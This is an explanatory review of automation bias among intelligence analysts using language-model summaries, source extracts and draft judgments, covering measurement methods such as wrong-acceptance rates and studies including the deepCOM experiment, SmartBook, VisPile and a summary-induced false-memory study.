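# Automation Bias Toward Language-Model Summaries and Assessments in Intelligence Analysis

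## What does automation bias mean when the machine's output is text?

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. Much of the early research concerned aviation and monitoring tasks, where the output was an alarm, a reading or a recommended action. More recently, the same problem has arisen in intelligence analysis, where analysts now read fluent prose produced by large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Some of that text is wrong, and some may contain planted content, meaning false or slanted material that an adversary has put where the model or the analyst will read it.

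Automation bias is harder to define when the machine's output is text. An alarm either goes off or doesn't, and investigators can usually establish afterwards whether there was a fault. But a paragraph about a foreign army may make eight claims, one of them wrong, and a reader can absorb the wrong one without deciding to believe it. Whether that reader "accepted" the paragraph depends on what the experimenter counts as acceptance.

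### What the analyst does and where the model comes in

Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024), in *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, describe British intelligence work as a cycle of four functions, in which officials set the questions, the agencies collect material, analysts assess it, and the finished product goes to ministers and senior officials. In practice the stages overlap. The "all-source" analyst works at the assessment stage with many kinds of reports, most incomplete and some unreliable. The analyst sorts them, judges how far to trust each source, tests competing explanations, and writes an assessment that states what remains unknown. The body that produces the assessment is responsible for it, including, in the view of Hughes and colleagues, for the error rates of any AI used to produce it.

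The US standard is Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), *Analytic Standards* (2015), from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. It requires analysts to describe the quality of their sources, distinguish reported information from their own assumptions and judgments, and weigh alternative explanations. They must also express probability in fixed terms. For example, "likely" means 55 to 80 percent.

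Suppose an analyst receives forty reports about an army brigade near a disputed border. A language model can write a summary, which is a shorter text made from one or more source documents, such as one page in place of the forty reports. It can return a source extract, which is a passage or fact taken from a document and shown as an answer or as support for one, such as the sentence in one report that mentions fuel deliveries. It can also propose a draft judgment, which is an assessment, probability or recommendation that the analyst may adopt, such as "the brigade is likely to cross the border within two weeks."

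Some tools rely on retrieval-augmented generation, in which the model first fetches documents and then answers from them. *Measuring LLM Compliance with Analytic Tradecraft Standards*, an Air University paper by the intelligence staff of a US Air Force wing, calls the ability to condense everything the agencies know on a topic "too powerful a tool to ignore". It also notes that models invent facts and sometimes whole sources, and that the same input can yield different outputs on different occasions. It adds that nobody would trust a human analyst who worked that way.

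AI appeals to analysts because it could save them time. Hughes and colleagues cite a US estimate of more than 45 days a year for an all-source analyst, on tasks such as transcription and research. They also warn that checking the output by hand could use up the hours saved, which means an analyst saves more time by checking less.

### Gathering information and making the decision

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish automation that gathers and arranges information from automation that selects a conclusion or an action. A radar display that highlights an aircraft is an example of the first kind, and a system that recommends firing at the aircraft is an example of the second. People who receive gathered information still have to draw the conclusion themselves and may notice in the process that something does not fit, whereas those who receive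 a recommendation must make a deliberate effort to reconsider a conclusion they have already been given.

Extracting source material is mostly information gathering, while drafting judgments is part of deciding. Summaries are harder to classify because a model that condenses forty reports has to select what matters. If it writes that "reporting indicates preparations for an attack" but omits two reports of a scheduled exercise, the analyst receives a conclusion presented as a summary. Hughes and colleagues raise a related risk, that summarising and sorting by machine could keep analysts searching one body of material while the relevant information is elsewhere.

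There is a little evidence that officials distinguish between what AI finds and what it concludes. Hughes and colleagues held interviews and focus groups with 30 analysts, assessment staff and other officials, then ran a tabletop exercise on election security with 16 senior officials, using fictitious outputs from a plausible machine-learning classifier. Decision-makers generally had more confidence in AI's ability to identify events than in its ability to determine causes, and they trusted its findings more when a non-AI source corroborated them. However, the exercise participants knew that researchers were watching, the imagined system was a classifier rather than a language model, and the exercise did not test how often anyone accepted a false output. The result therefore concerns stated trust, which may not match how people use text output in practice.

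### Commission, omission and reliance

*AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides the resulting mistakes into errors of commission and omission. A commission error is accepting or acting on a wrong machine output, as when an analyst repeats a model's false claim that bridging equipment has reached the border. An omission error is missing something because the machine did not mention it, as when an analyst never learns of a scheduled exercise that the model's summary left out. Omissions are harder to catch in prose because there is no false sentence to notice.

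Kahn and colleagues attribute automation bias to the user, the design of the system and the organisation that sets the rules for its use. In one of their cases, which did not involve AI, the UK Post Office relied on a faulty accounting system and wrongly prosecuted 736 sub-postmasters despite substantial evidence that the system was at fault. This case is closer to intelligence work than most examples from aviation because people believed a written record.

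Definitions differ slightly, and the difference affects how to read an experiment. Kahn and colleagues treat favouring the machine despite contradictory evidence as the severe form of the bias. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) includes discounting contradictory information in its definition. A participant who accepts a false summary without access to the source documents has made a commission error, but had nothing to check the summary against and no contrary evidence to ignore. The error counts as automation bias only if the participant had some basis for doubting the summary, for example sources they could have opened or knowledge they already had.

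The effort needed to correct an error appears to affect automation bias. Bengio and colleagues report a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions, some of them wrong. Participants were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra work, or when they had more favourable attitudes to AI. Data labelling is very different from intelligence analysis, but an analyst who has to open six documents to verify one sentence also faces extra work.

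Overreliance means accepting outputs more often than their accuracy warrants. Automation bias can cause it, and so can haste, unfamiliarity with the subject or a manager's instruction. Appropriate reliance means accepting outputs when they are right and rejecting them when they are wrong. Measuring it requires both the rate at which analysts accept correct outputs and the rate at which they reject wrong ones, because an analyst who rejects everything makes no commission errors but gets no use from the tool. Bias against automation can also cause harm, and Kahn and colleagues include a case of this involving the US Navy's AEGIS combat system.

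### The concern inside the profession

Intelligence practitioners tend to describe the danger more broadly than this vocabulary does. They argue that generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight. Under time pressure, analysts may accept them without examining them, and drift from making sense of the evidence to judging a machine's account of it. If the model also helped frame the question, its influence began before there was any conclusion to check. Junior analysts could lose the exchanges with mentors through which they learn judgment, and a whole office could settle on the same mainstream reading.

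Hughes and colleagues add the problem of anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first information received. In their example, an early AI-based report predicts an imminent attack, and decision-makers still see a high threat after human analysts judge the risk to be lower. Hughes and colleagues also suggest that analysts who believe a system is infallible may stop challenging it.

Nearly all of this is argument rather than measurement. The anchoring case is an illustration, and the practitioners who warn about framing, mentoring and convergence give reasons but no counts of analysts' errors. The same caution applies to the idea that machine-written text persuades people more than image cueing, in which a machine marks or names a possible target in an image for a person to confirm.

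Studies have measured related effects in people who are not analysts. Bengio and colleagues describe one in which writing with a chatbot's help shifted both the text and the writers' own opinions towards the views the model suggested. In another, clinicians' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6 percent lower three months after AI support was introduced. These findings make the worry about analysts plausible, but they do not show how large the effect would be among them. Analysts' training in doubting sources might protect them, or it might not carry over to a tool that their own employer supplies.

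### How experimenters measure acceptance

The most direct measure of automation bias is the wrong-acceptance rate, the share of wrong machine outputs that participants accept as correct. To calculate it, experimenters must know which outputs are wrong, so they either insert the errors themselves or choose questions with known answers.

The overall acceptance rate, the share of all outputs that people accept, is not a substitute. In an invented example, a tool gives an analyst 100 statements and the analyst accepts 90.

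| Wrong statements among the 100 | Statements accepted | Wrong statements accepted | Wrong-acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90 | 0 | not defined |
| 5 | 90 | between 0 and 5 | between 0% and 100% |
| 30 | 90 | between 20 and 30 | between 67% and 100% |

If an analyst accepts 90 of 100 statements and five of the 100 are wrong, the analyst may have caught all five or none. If thirty are wrong, the analyst must have accepted at least twenty of them, because only seventy statements were true. In general, if W of N outputs are wrong and the analyst accepts A outputs, the number of wrong outputs accepted is at least A − (N − W), or zero if that is negative, and at most the smaller of A and W. The share of wrong outputs therefore only sets limits on this number, and the limits are sometimes very wide. An exact figure requires a record of which statements the analyst accepted.

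A wrong-acceptance rate also needs to be compared with a control group, since some people would have made the same mistake unaided. If 40 percent of people without the tool choose a certain false answer, and 55 percent of people with it do, the tool accounts for only 15 of the 55 percentage points.

Some experimenters make the comparison within each person. Participants answer first, then see the machine's answer, and the switch rate is the share who change their own. Switching to a correct answer is an improvement, so the switch rate means little unless the experimenter separates the cases where the machine was right from those where it was wrong. Answering first may also change how participants respond to the machine, because they now have an answer to defend. An analyst who opens the summary before reading any of the reports has not yet formed one.

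Accuracy on wrong items is the share of questions that participants answer correctly when the machine's output is wrong. On yes-or-no questions, it equals one minus the wrong-acceptance rate. With five options, a participant can reject the machine's answer and still pick another wrong one, so 30 percent accuracy does not mean that participants followed the machine 70 percent of the time.

Many intelligence questions have no known correct answer, or will have one only after the events in question. Experimenters then often compare participants' judgments with those of experienced analysts. This is a weaker standard, because experts can share a mistake and a participant can agree with them for bad reasons.

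Omission errors need to be studied separately, because readers can't accept or reject a fact that is missing from the text. An experimenter has to list what the source documents contained, then test what readers know or write after seeing only the model's version.

### How often current models are wrong

Models vary greatly in how often their outputs are wrong. A recent test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1* from the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis, measures factual recall in fields such as business, law, health and engineering. Each model answers 3,000 open-answer questions, according to the firm's *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The test's "hallucination rate" measures how often a model guesses when it does not know the answer. It is the number of questions the model answered wrongly divided by the number it answered wrongly, partially or not at all.

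Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), published in November, reports a rate at maximum effort of 59 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55 percent for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. At about the start of that month, Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate on the test, 4 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11 percent. Such figures soon become outdated; on an earlier set of questions, for example, Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded a fall from 92 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51 percent for GPT-6 Astra.

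A guessing rate of 59 percent means that a model gives a wrong answer to 59 percent of the questions it does not answer correctly, not that 59 percent of all its answers are false. At the start of November, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the best accuracy on the test, at 68 percent. Out of 100 questions, a model with that accuracy and a guessing rate of 59 percent would answer 68 correctly and about 19 wrongly, and would give a partial answer or none to the other 13. Roughly 22 percent of its full answers would be false, compared with fewer than 2 percent for a model with the same accuracy and a guessing rate of 4 percent. Two tools with the same accuracy can thus leave the reader with very different amounts of error to catch. The questions are deliberately hard, since Artificial Analysis removed those that had become too easy for current models, so neither percentage applies to an analyst's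 ordinary queries.

The test measures what a model can recall, not how faithful it is to supplied documents. An analyst with forty reports wants to know whether the summary matches them. Artificial Analysis runs other tests that come closer to this, including Harvey LAB-AA, which gives models legal tasks and checks each finished piece of work against the source documents. Work that contains a material fabrication gets no credit, even if it meets every other criterion.

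Models can also leave out important information, and a newer model can do this more often than the one it replaces. GPT-6.2 Sol scored 14 points lower than its predecessor on a question-answering test in software engineering, and Artificial Analysis traced the drop to answers that more often omitted key facts.

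## What happened when intelligence analysts and trainees worked with language models?

A model's errors do less harm if readers catch them. A few researchers have given language-model output to intelligence analysts or trainees, mostly to find out whether the tools helped. The most informative of these studies for automation bias is a German experiment in which the tool happened to answer two of the questions incorrectly.

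### An experiment with 29 soldiers

Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues (2025), in *The use of artificial intelligence in military intelligence*, recruited 30 soldiers aged 20 to 33 from a master's programme in intelligence and security studies at the University of the Bundeswehr Munich. They randomly assigned the soldiers to work with or without an AI tool and later excluded one for technical reasons, leaving 14 with the tool and 15 without it.

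The German AI company Aleph Alpha, which employs one of the study's four authors, developed the tool, a demonstrator called deepCOM. Participants could type a full question and get a short answer from a language model, along with the passage the answer came from. The model also summarised articles by reducing each paragraph to one sentence. It did this mainly by deleting parts of sentences, because summaries in the model's own words tended to include facts from its training data that were not in the article. A third function labelled the people, places, times and organisations in each text. The control group used the same interface with an ordinary keyword search, and saw the first words of each paragraph instead of a summary.

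The material was 50 news articles, in several languages, from the days around the gas attack on the Syrian town of Khan Shaykhun on 4 April 2017, which killed at least 86 people. Western governments said the Syrian air force had dropped sarin. Syria, Russia and Iran said conventional bombs had hit a rebel store or factory containing the gas. About a third of the articles were directly useful, another third mentioned the attack in passing, and the rest had nothing to do with it. All of them contained the words "Syria" and "poison gas", so searching for those words could not separate the useful articles from the others.

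Participants took the role of an analyst briefing a military leader. They had 25 minutes to answer 21 questions in their own words, with at least one source for each answer. In the remaining five minutes, they rated the probability of 19 statements on a five-point scale, for example that the gas was exclusively sarin, and stated their confidence as high, medium or low. Nitzl and colleagues based the answer key on the work of seven military intelligence experts, who had been soldiers for an average of 21.5 years. The experts did the same task without the AI functions or a time limit, and took 3 hours and 49 minutes on average.

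### Where the tool helped

*The Use of Artificial Intelligence in Military Intelligence* (Nitzl, Cyran and colleagues, 2024), an earlier draft of the same study, gives the average points for each block of questions. The p-value is the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the tool made no difference.

| Questions | With AI | Without AI | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place and time of the attack, control of the area | 3.57 | 2.47 | 0.002 |
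| Evidence for and against a gas release, substances used | 2.50 | 2.20 | 0.365 |
| Casualties and damage | 3.57 | 2.13 | below 0.001 |
| Whom each government blamed | 2.14 | 1.40 | 0.061 |
| Competing accounts of how the gas escaped | 1.71 | 1.00 | 0.219 |
| The US air strike that followed | 3.21 | 1.40 | 0.053 |
| Reactions to the air strike | 1.50 | 0.87 | 0.378 |
| All 21 questions | 18.21 | 11.47 | 0.007 |

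The clearest gains came on questions with short factual answers, such as who controlled the area or how many people were injured. The differences were not statistically significant on questions that called for longer, more argumentative answers. Nitzl and colleagues conclude that the benefit shrinks as the information becomes more complex and ambiguous.

That conclusion goes a little further than the numbers support. The AI group averaged higher in every block, and its average was 71 percent higher on the competing accounts of the gas release, compared with 45 percent higher in the first block. The gap on the competing accounts was not statistically significant, at least partly because the two groups were small and scores varied so much within them. Most of the argumentative questions also came late, when participants were running out of time. The best evidence of a small benefit comes from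 the second block, which was early in the test and in which the AI group averaged only 0.3 points higher. That block also contained one of the questions that the AI search got wrong.

The experimenters gave both the AI group and the control group a 30-minute limit, so the experiment does not measure how much time the tool saves. In the earlier draft, Nitzl and colleagues infer a massive saving by comparing the AI group's 30 minutes with the experts' time.

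In the second part, the AI group's probability ratings were closer overall to the experts' than the control group's were, though the difference was barely significant (p = 0.047). The gain was clear for two groups of statements, those about the type of gas and those about American motives for the air strike. Nitzl and colleagues attribute the gain on motives to the control group getting through the articles more slowly and so knowing less about the strike.

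The AI group's confidence did not differ significantly from the control group's. On a scale from 1 (low) to 3 (high), participants averaged 2.02 and the experts averaged 2.38. Participants rated their confidence only on the statements in the second part, so this result doesn't rule out that the tool made people overconfident. The experimenters did not ask how confident participants were in the answers that the search got wrong, which would be the important measure for automation bias.

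### Two questions with nothing to find

Two of the 21 questions were trick questions. One asked which other nations had taken part in the US air strike, and the correct answer was "None". The other asked what pointed to a conventional explosion without a release of poison gas, and "Nothing" was an acceptable answer because no side disputed that gas had escaped.

The AI search answered both incorrectly. Nitzl and colleagues attribute this to the model always finding some passage that could answer the question. Some current models guess far less, at least in Artificial Analysis's tests of recall.

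Each question therefore gave participants a chance to make a commission error. The false answer came with a real passage from a real article, which participants could have opened to check. Anyone who had time to check and copied the answer anyway would fit the definition of automation bias fairly well.

Nitzl and colleagues do not report how many participants copied a wrong answer in either version of the study. They also do not report how many put these two questions to the search, so the number who saw the wrong answers is unknown. Readers therefore cannot calculate a wrong-acceptance rate from the published results. The journal article refers them to a supplementary dataset, but they could calculate the rate from it only if it included each participant's written answers to the two questions and a record of who had seen the search result.

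The scores limit how many people could have copied the search's wrong answers, but too loosely to be very useful. Nitzl and colleagues chart the average score on each question and report that the AI group did better on all of them except Item 19. If the numbering follows the question list in the earlier draft, Item 19 asks how Germany reacted to the air strike, and the trick questions that the search got wrong are Items 5 and 17. The AI group therefore outscored the control group on both trick questions. Assuming that wrong answers earned no points, at least one of the 14 people with the tool must have answered each trick question correctly, so at most 13 could have copied the wrong answer to it.

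The AI group may have scored higher on these items for several reasons. Some participants may have read the passage and seen that it did not answer the question, and others may not have used the search for that question. Time probably also mattered, at least on Item 17. Scores in both groups fell towards the end of the first part as the 25 minutes ran out, and an unanswered question presumably earned no more than a wrong answer. If the tool let more people reach Item 17, the group's average could have risen even if several of them copied the false answer.

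Item 5 came early enough for time to matter less, but it was hard for everyone. Both groups did much worse on Items 4 to 6 than on questions such as those about deaths and legal status. People without the AI search also failed to write "Nothing", perhaps because the instructions required a source for every answer and an absence is hard to cite. Counting wrong answers only in the AI group would therefore have exaggerated the tool's influence.

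In the second part, the average distance between participants' ratings of the rival accounts and the experts' ratings was 0.79 with the tool and 0.86 without it. That difference could easily be due to chance. If a false answer about a conventional explosion had made the Russian and Syrian account seem more plausible, the AI group's ratings might have been further from the experts'. The result is only weak evidence against such an effect, because the Russian and Syrian account also involved a release of gas, and a few misled participants could easily have little effect on an average of 14 people's ratings.

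Participants did react to errors that they could see at a glance. Three said they had planned to use the labelling function to find relevant articles but gave up on it, partly because it classified people as places. It is harder to notice that no other country joined the air strike, because a reader has to distrust an answer that comes with a supporting passage and then check it against other articles under time pressure.

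### One analyst's edits to SmartBook

*SMARTBOOK* (Reddy, Lee and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that turns news coverage into situation reports, which inform decision-makers about a developing crisis. The system groups articles by event, uses a language model to write strategic questions about each event, selects up to five relevant passages per question, and has the model summarise them with citations. Reddy and colleagues tested it mainly on the war in Ukraine, using GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, which are now several generations old. They report that editing removed under 2.5 percent of the generated text, and conclude that SmartBook gives analysts a valuable foundation. That figure may not settle whether analysts find much to correct in machine-written text.

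The figure comes from one senior analyst, who had ten years' experience and worked at a US defence and security firm. The analyst edited 94 randomly chosen summaries until they met professional standards, deleting 2.3 percent of the text and adding 49.6 percent. About 15 percent of the summaries needed no changes.

One explanation is that the text was good. Another is that the analyst concentrated on filling gaps and did not closely check what was already there. Reddy and colleagues provide some evidence for testing these explanations. They asked the same analyst to look at the source passages and classify the errors in the summaries that had needed changes. More than half of these summaries were incomplete. Inaccurate information accounted for 18.6 percent and irrelevant information for 14.6 percent.

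Even at these error rates, the analyst could have corrected every error that he or she recognised while deleting very little text. If the percentages apply to the 85 percent of summaries that the analyst changed, about 16 percent of all the summaries contained something inaccurate. If the summaries were of similar length, the 2.3 percent of text that the analyst deleted would equal about a seventh of each inaccurate summary, enough to remove a false clause or two. If the analyst also cut irrelevant material from a further 12 percent of summaries, the deletions would average about a twelfth of each affected summary.

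The same analyst edited the summaries and classified their faults, so a false statement that the analyst missed the first time could easily go unnoticed again. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (2026), a study of an AI assistant in a computer-security operations centre, faced a similar difficulty. It did not treat the analysts there as independent judges of the assistant's accuracy, because the assistant's reasoning had influenced them.

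An automated check gives some reason to suspect that the analyst checked the text only lightly. Reddy and colleagues used a separate model to judge whether the cited passages supported each sentence, and only 69.2 percent of sentences had full support. An unsupported sentence may still be true, and the checking model makes mistakes. The analyst may also have repaired some of these sentences by adding evidence, since additions took up most of the editing effort. Still, given this result, the low deletion figure is not good evidence that the text was accurate.

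The paper contains an example of how easily a reader can miss an error in fluent text. One sample summary, about a missile strike on the city of Dnipro, names a 15-year-old girl among the dead as Kyrylo Tymoshenko, who was a man and a deputy head of the Ukrainian president's office. Reddy and colleagues print the summary to illustrate tactically useful information and do not comment on the name.

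Ten military analysts, with between one and ten years' experience of writing intelligence reports, also tried SmartBook. At first they examined its sources and claims thoroughly, but they did this less as they became familiar with the system. By the end, eight of the ten agreed that the information was accurate and reliable. Three felt no need for further research before trusting it, three felt they needed to do more, and two said their trust would depend on how much damage a mistake could do.

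Checking less can be reasonable if earlier checks found no problems, but it could also be how people develop automation bias toward a tool that is usually right. Reddy and colleagues did not record whether the statements these analysts left unchecked were accurate, but given the senior analyst's error counts, some were probably inaccurate. Comparing the analysts' checking with the actual errors would have shown whether their growing trust was justified.

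The balance between missing and false information may not be unique to SmartBook. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) ran experiments with 18 security analysts and 50 real computer-security incidents. Summaries the model wrote on its own left out details and contained factual errors. Results were more promising when analysts worked with the model.

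### Analysts who wanted to read less

Coscia and Endert (2025) ran a smaller study, *VisPile*, with six professional analysts from US intelligence agencies. Each had an hour to explore 845 fictional news reports about a kidnapping on an invented island. The software let them sort the reports into piles and have GPT-3.5 Turbo, already an old model by then, summarise a pile or answer questions about it.

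The analysts mainly tried functions that let them avoid reading. One said, "There's a lot of features for not reading documents," and wanted to use them. Another trusted the model to find information in a large collection better than a person would, and preferred to start from its answer. Analysts who work this way have not formed their own view of the documents before they read the model's output.

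All six analysts were concerned about trust, and several ran into errors. The model made up the meaning of an acronym for one analyst and gave another inconsistent answers. For a third, it missed a fact that was in the documents, and the analyst could not tell whether the fact was absent or the model had failed to find it. An omission leaves even a suspicious reader with this uncertainty. Researchers have studied how well people notice and remember what a summary leaves out, but mostly outside intelligence work.

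Three of the analysts checked facts with a button that linked each generated sentence to the most similar sentence in the documents. Similar wording does not guarantee support, since a source sentence that contradicts the generated one may share most of its words. Coscia and Endert collected comments on the tool during free exploration and did not count how many false statements the analysts saw or accepted.

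### A shift handover with 59 documents

Intelligence analysts often hand work to one another at the end of a shift, and errors can be handed over too. Paletz, Kane and colleagues (2024), in *Developing HATIT*, used interviews with intelligence professionals to build a laboratory version of this handover. Participants had to make sense of 59 documents, totalling hundreds of pages, about a fictional world. Some had no AI, and the others worked with Illuminate, a simple agent that summarised documents in a conversational style and grouped social media posts by topic.

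Participants with the agent had a more accurate picture of which team member knew what, but they also reported more frustration and time pressure. The experiment took place before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, so some of the frustration may be because the agent was unfamiliar and limited. The added time pressure is still relevant because the agent supplied summaries, and practitioners expect analysts to accept text uncritically when they feel rushed.

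The experiment was part of the University of Maryland's *Human-Agent Teaming on Intelligence Tasks* project, which was also meant to study errors. Its questions included whether a chatbot would reduce or worsen "inaccuracy blindness" at handovers, and how people could deal with the AI's own inaccuracies. But the main findings from the handover experiment are about teamwork and workload. They may not apply directly to trained analysts because, according to a university announcement, the researchers wanted a task that people with minimal training could do.

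### The REASON programme

The US government has planned what may be the most ambitious evaluation with analysts. In 2023, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, invited proposals under its *REASON* programme for software that comments on an analyst's draft. IARPA compares the software to a grammar checker for evidence and reasoning. It would point out evidence missing from the draft, including contrary evidence, and identify weak arguments, but it would not write the report.

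IARPA's *Using REASON to Improve Intel Analysis* describes a planned investment of nearly four years, with an independent team to evaluate the systems. According to GovConWire's *IARPA Army Issue BAA on Intelligence Analysis Report Program*, the programme has three phases, each with several rounds of testing. Each round uses about 20 problems, and each problem includes a draft report and the question it should answer. IARPA's page on the programme gives no results.

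The important difference from deepCOM and SmartBook is that analysts write a draft before they see the machine's suggestions. The evaluation, however, is meant to test whether the software helps analysts find valuable evidence and produce better reports. The software can also recommend irrelevant evidence or criticise a sound argument. Evaluators need to record how analysts respond to such bad comments, because they cannot tell from an improvement in average report quality how often analysts follow them.

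### Measures of usefulness

The German experiment has the same limitation. Suppose a participant with the tool answers five more questions correctly than a colleague without it, but also copies two false answers. The participant still scores higher. But if the colleague left those two questions blank, the military leader who reads the participant's briefing gets two false statements that the colleague's briefing doesn't contain. The tool probably was useful, but an average score doesn't show these added false statements.

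The other measures have similar gaps. Edit counts leave out changes that analysts should have made but didn't, and interviews depend on people having noticed the errors. These measures were sensible for researchers who wanted to know whether a tool was worth developing, but none of them gives a wrong-acceptance rate.

Researchers can study intelligence analysts, though getting access to them is difficult. Confidentiality agreements limited whom Reddy and colleagues could recruit. *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, by Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues, reports a randomised experiment conducted in 2024 with US government intelligence analysts on recognising AI-generated images.

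*Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a review of research on these tools, found no paper that tested whether AI support improves the speed, accuracy or calibration (how closely stated probabilities match how often events occur) of the decisions that intelligence is meant to inform.

Agencies are adopting AI without waiting for such tests. According to Semafor's *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans* (2026), the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, expects AI "co-workers" in all of its analytic platforms within two years. None of the studies of analysts estimates how often people using those platforms would accept a false statement.

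## What do readers miss when a summary is wrong or leaves something out?

A summary can mislead its reader by making a false statement, changing the emphasis of the source documents, or leaving out something important. Suppose again that two of the forty reports about the army brigade describe a scheduled exercise. If the model writes that the army has cancelled the exercise, it has made a false statement. If it describes fuel and ammunition deliveries at length and mentions the exercise in half a sentence, it has changed the emphasis, even though every sentence is true. If it leaves out the exercise, the analyst has no reason to think there was one.

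A reader can catch a false statement with a single contrary fact, from memory or from the source report. Noticing a change of emphasis takes some sense of all forty reports, because no single report contradicts the summary. Omissions are even harder to notice. Analysts often want a link from each sentence to its source because, as Violet B, Conroy and colleagues (2025) put it in *Where did you get that?*, they can report nothing without knowing where it came from. These links help readers catch false statements but not omissions, because the summary has no link for a fact the model left out.

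Every summary leaves things out, so whether an omission is an error depends on what the reader wants to know. A model summarising the forty reports for someone who asked about fuel stocks could reasonably drop the exercise. The same summary would mislead a colleague who later used it to judge whether the brigade was about to attack. Harrison, Evans and colleagues make a related point in *SummShaper*, that a summary will be more effective if the system takes account of what the analyst wants it for, such as saving time.

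### What analysts remember a day later

In *Evaluating Automated Summarization with Analyst Memories*, Evans, Anderson and colleagues (2025) examined what intelligence analysts remember of the documents and summaries they read. They did this feasibility study for the Laboratory for Analytic Sciences, a research centre at North Carolina State University, mainly to find a way to grade automatic summaries by comparing them with what analysts remembered of the full texts one day later. The memories were comparable to the summaries, but Evans and colleagues concluded that the method probably needed changes before anyone could use it for grading.

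In a comparison of analysts' memories of full texts and summaries, analysts recalled more details from the full texts but more often worked the summaries into broad statements about several documents.

Details matter because they can expose an error later. An analyst who remembers that the brigade left its field hospital in barracks may question a claim that it is ready to attack, while one who remembers only that "the brigade is preparing" has less reason to doubt it. But combining documents into broader statements is a large part of an analyst's job, so the difference isn't necessarily a loss. The study tested what analysts remembered, not whether those who had read summaries were more likely to accept something false.

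Older research suggests that good summaries can help memory. Reder and Anderson (1980), in *A comparison of texts and their summaries*, compared college textbook chapters with summaries of their main points. The summaries had a consistent advantage after 20 minutes, a week and 6 to 12 months. Presumably, someone who knew the subject chose those points well. If a model chooses the wrong points, readers may remember them just as easily.

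### A wrong road sign

*AI-Enabled Human Memory Manipulation* (Sim, Eiger and Kohno, 2026) studied both what models leave out and how a wrong summary affects people who have already seen the event. The study used two short animated clips of a car turning at a junction and hitting a pedestrian. The only meaningful difference is that one clip has a stop sign and the other a yield sign.

SmarterArticles' *AI Summaries Rewrite Memory* (2026) reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite each summarised each clip five times, producing 20 summaries. The instructions asked for a factual, neutral account of at least 300 words. Nineteen of the 20 summaries did not mention that the car hit the pedestrian, and on average they left out 51.6 percent of the event's central details. Every summary also contained between 7 and 21 mistakes. Some had extra pedestrians or vehicles, and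 in one the pedestrian never entered the road.

These figures show that a long summary can still leave out the most important fact. Someone who had not watched the clip would have read hundreds of words about a junction without any reason to ask about a collision. The figures are not an error rate for the tools that analysts use, because they come from 20 descriptions of nearly the same 25-second scene, neither model is among the newest, and summarising video is a different task from summarising reports.

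In the second part of the study, 328 people watched one of the clips. Between 24 and 48 hours later, they read a summary and answered 12 two-choice questions from memory. The researchers had edited the models' summaries so that some participants read about the wrong sign. Among people whose summary matched the clip, 83.6 percent identified the sign correctly, compared with 44.8 percent of those who read the misleading summary.

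After watching a clip that showed a sign, 55.2 percent of the people whose summary described the wrong sign chose it, compared with 16.4 percent of those who read an accurate summary. Participants had not simply forgotten the clip, since 96.6 percent correctly answered a question about whether it was day or night. Because they had seen the sign themselves, the experiment is closer to a test of automation bias than one in which people read only a summary would be.

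However, the gap of 39 percentage points is probably larger than the harm done by misleading summaries. Some people had presumably forgotten the sign or never noticed it. An accurate summary would have given them the right answer, and the gap includes that help too.

Choosing the wrong sign also does not prove that a person's memory had changed, since someone who had never noticed the sign could sensibly rely on the summary. However, *AI摘要恐釀虛假記憶* (2026), from the Taiwanese outlet Sun Media (商傳媒), reports that the effect was no weaker when participants knew that AI had produced the summary, and that it did not depend on their familiarity with AI or their trust in it. This counts somewhat against the explanation that people deliberately deferred to the summary, because those who distrusted AI should then have deferred less.

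The experiment tested only a false statement. Participants did not read summaries that left out the collision, so the study does not show whether an omission can weaken a person's memory of something they saw. People who had watched a car hit a pedestrian would probably notice if a summary left it out, but an analyst who had read forty reports the day before might not notice that a sentence from one of them was missing.

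### Security analysts with the records open

Kramer and colleagues gave their participants much better access to the source. The participants were 18 security analysts at Google, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience. They summarised computer-security incidents for colleagues, auditors and lawyers. As in intelligence work, the record of an incident may contain early guesses that later proved wrong. The model was Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now several generations old.

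In the first experiment, 15 analysts read the record of an incident in their usual tools, then chose the better of two summaries, one written by a colleague at the time of the incident and the other by the model. The summaries appeared as A and B in random order. One participant complained of "hallucinations" in a summary that a person had written, apparently believing it was the model's.

The analysts made 211 comparisons and preferred the human summary in 61 percent of them. They pointed out factual errors in the model's summary in 42 percent of comparisons and missing details in 35 percent. They criticised the facts in the human summary in only 4 percent. In one case, the model implied that malware had been blocked before it could run, when its first stage had run. In another, a reader without the record would learn from the model's summary that a key had been exposed, but not that investigators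 had found no evidence that anyone had used it.

These percentages include only the errors that analysts noticed and mentioned. The researchers who classified the comments could not add errors that every analyst had missed, because the incident records were too sensitive for them to see. Analysts also spent a median of only 3 minutes and 23 seconds reading an incident and comparing the two summaries.

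Comparing analysts' judgments of the same summary could reveal some of the missed errors. With 211 comparisons of 50 incidents, about four analysts judged each model summary on average. If one of them pointed out a false statement and the others did not, the others may have missed it. But the published totals count comparisons, so they do not show how often this happened.

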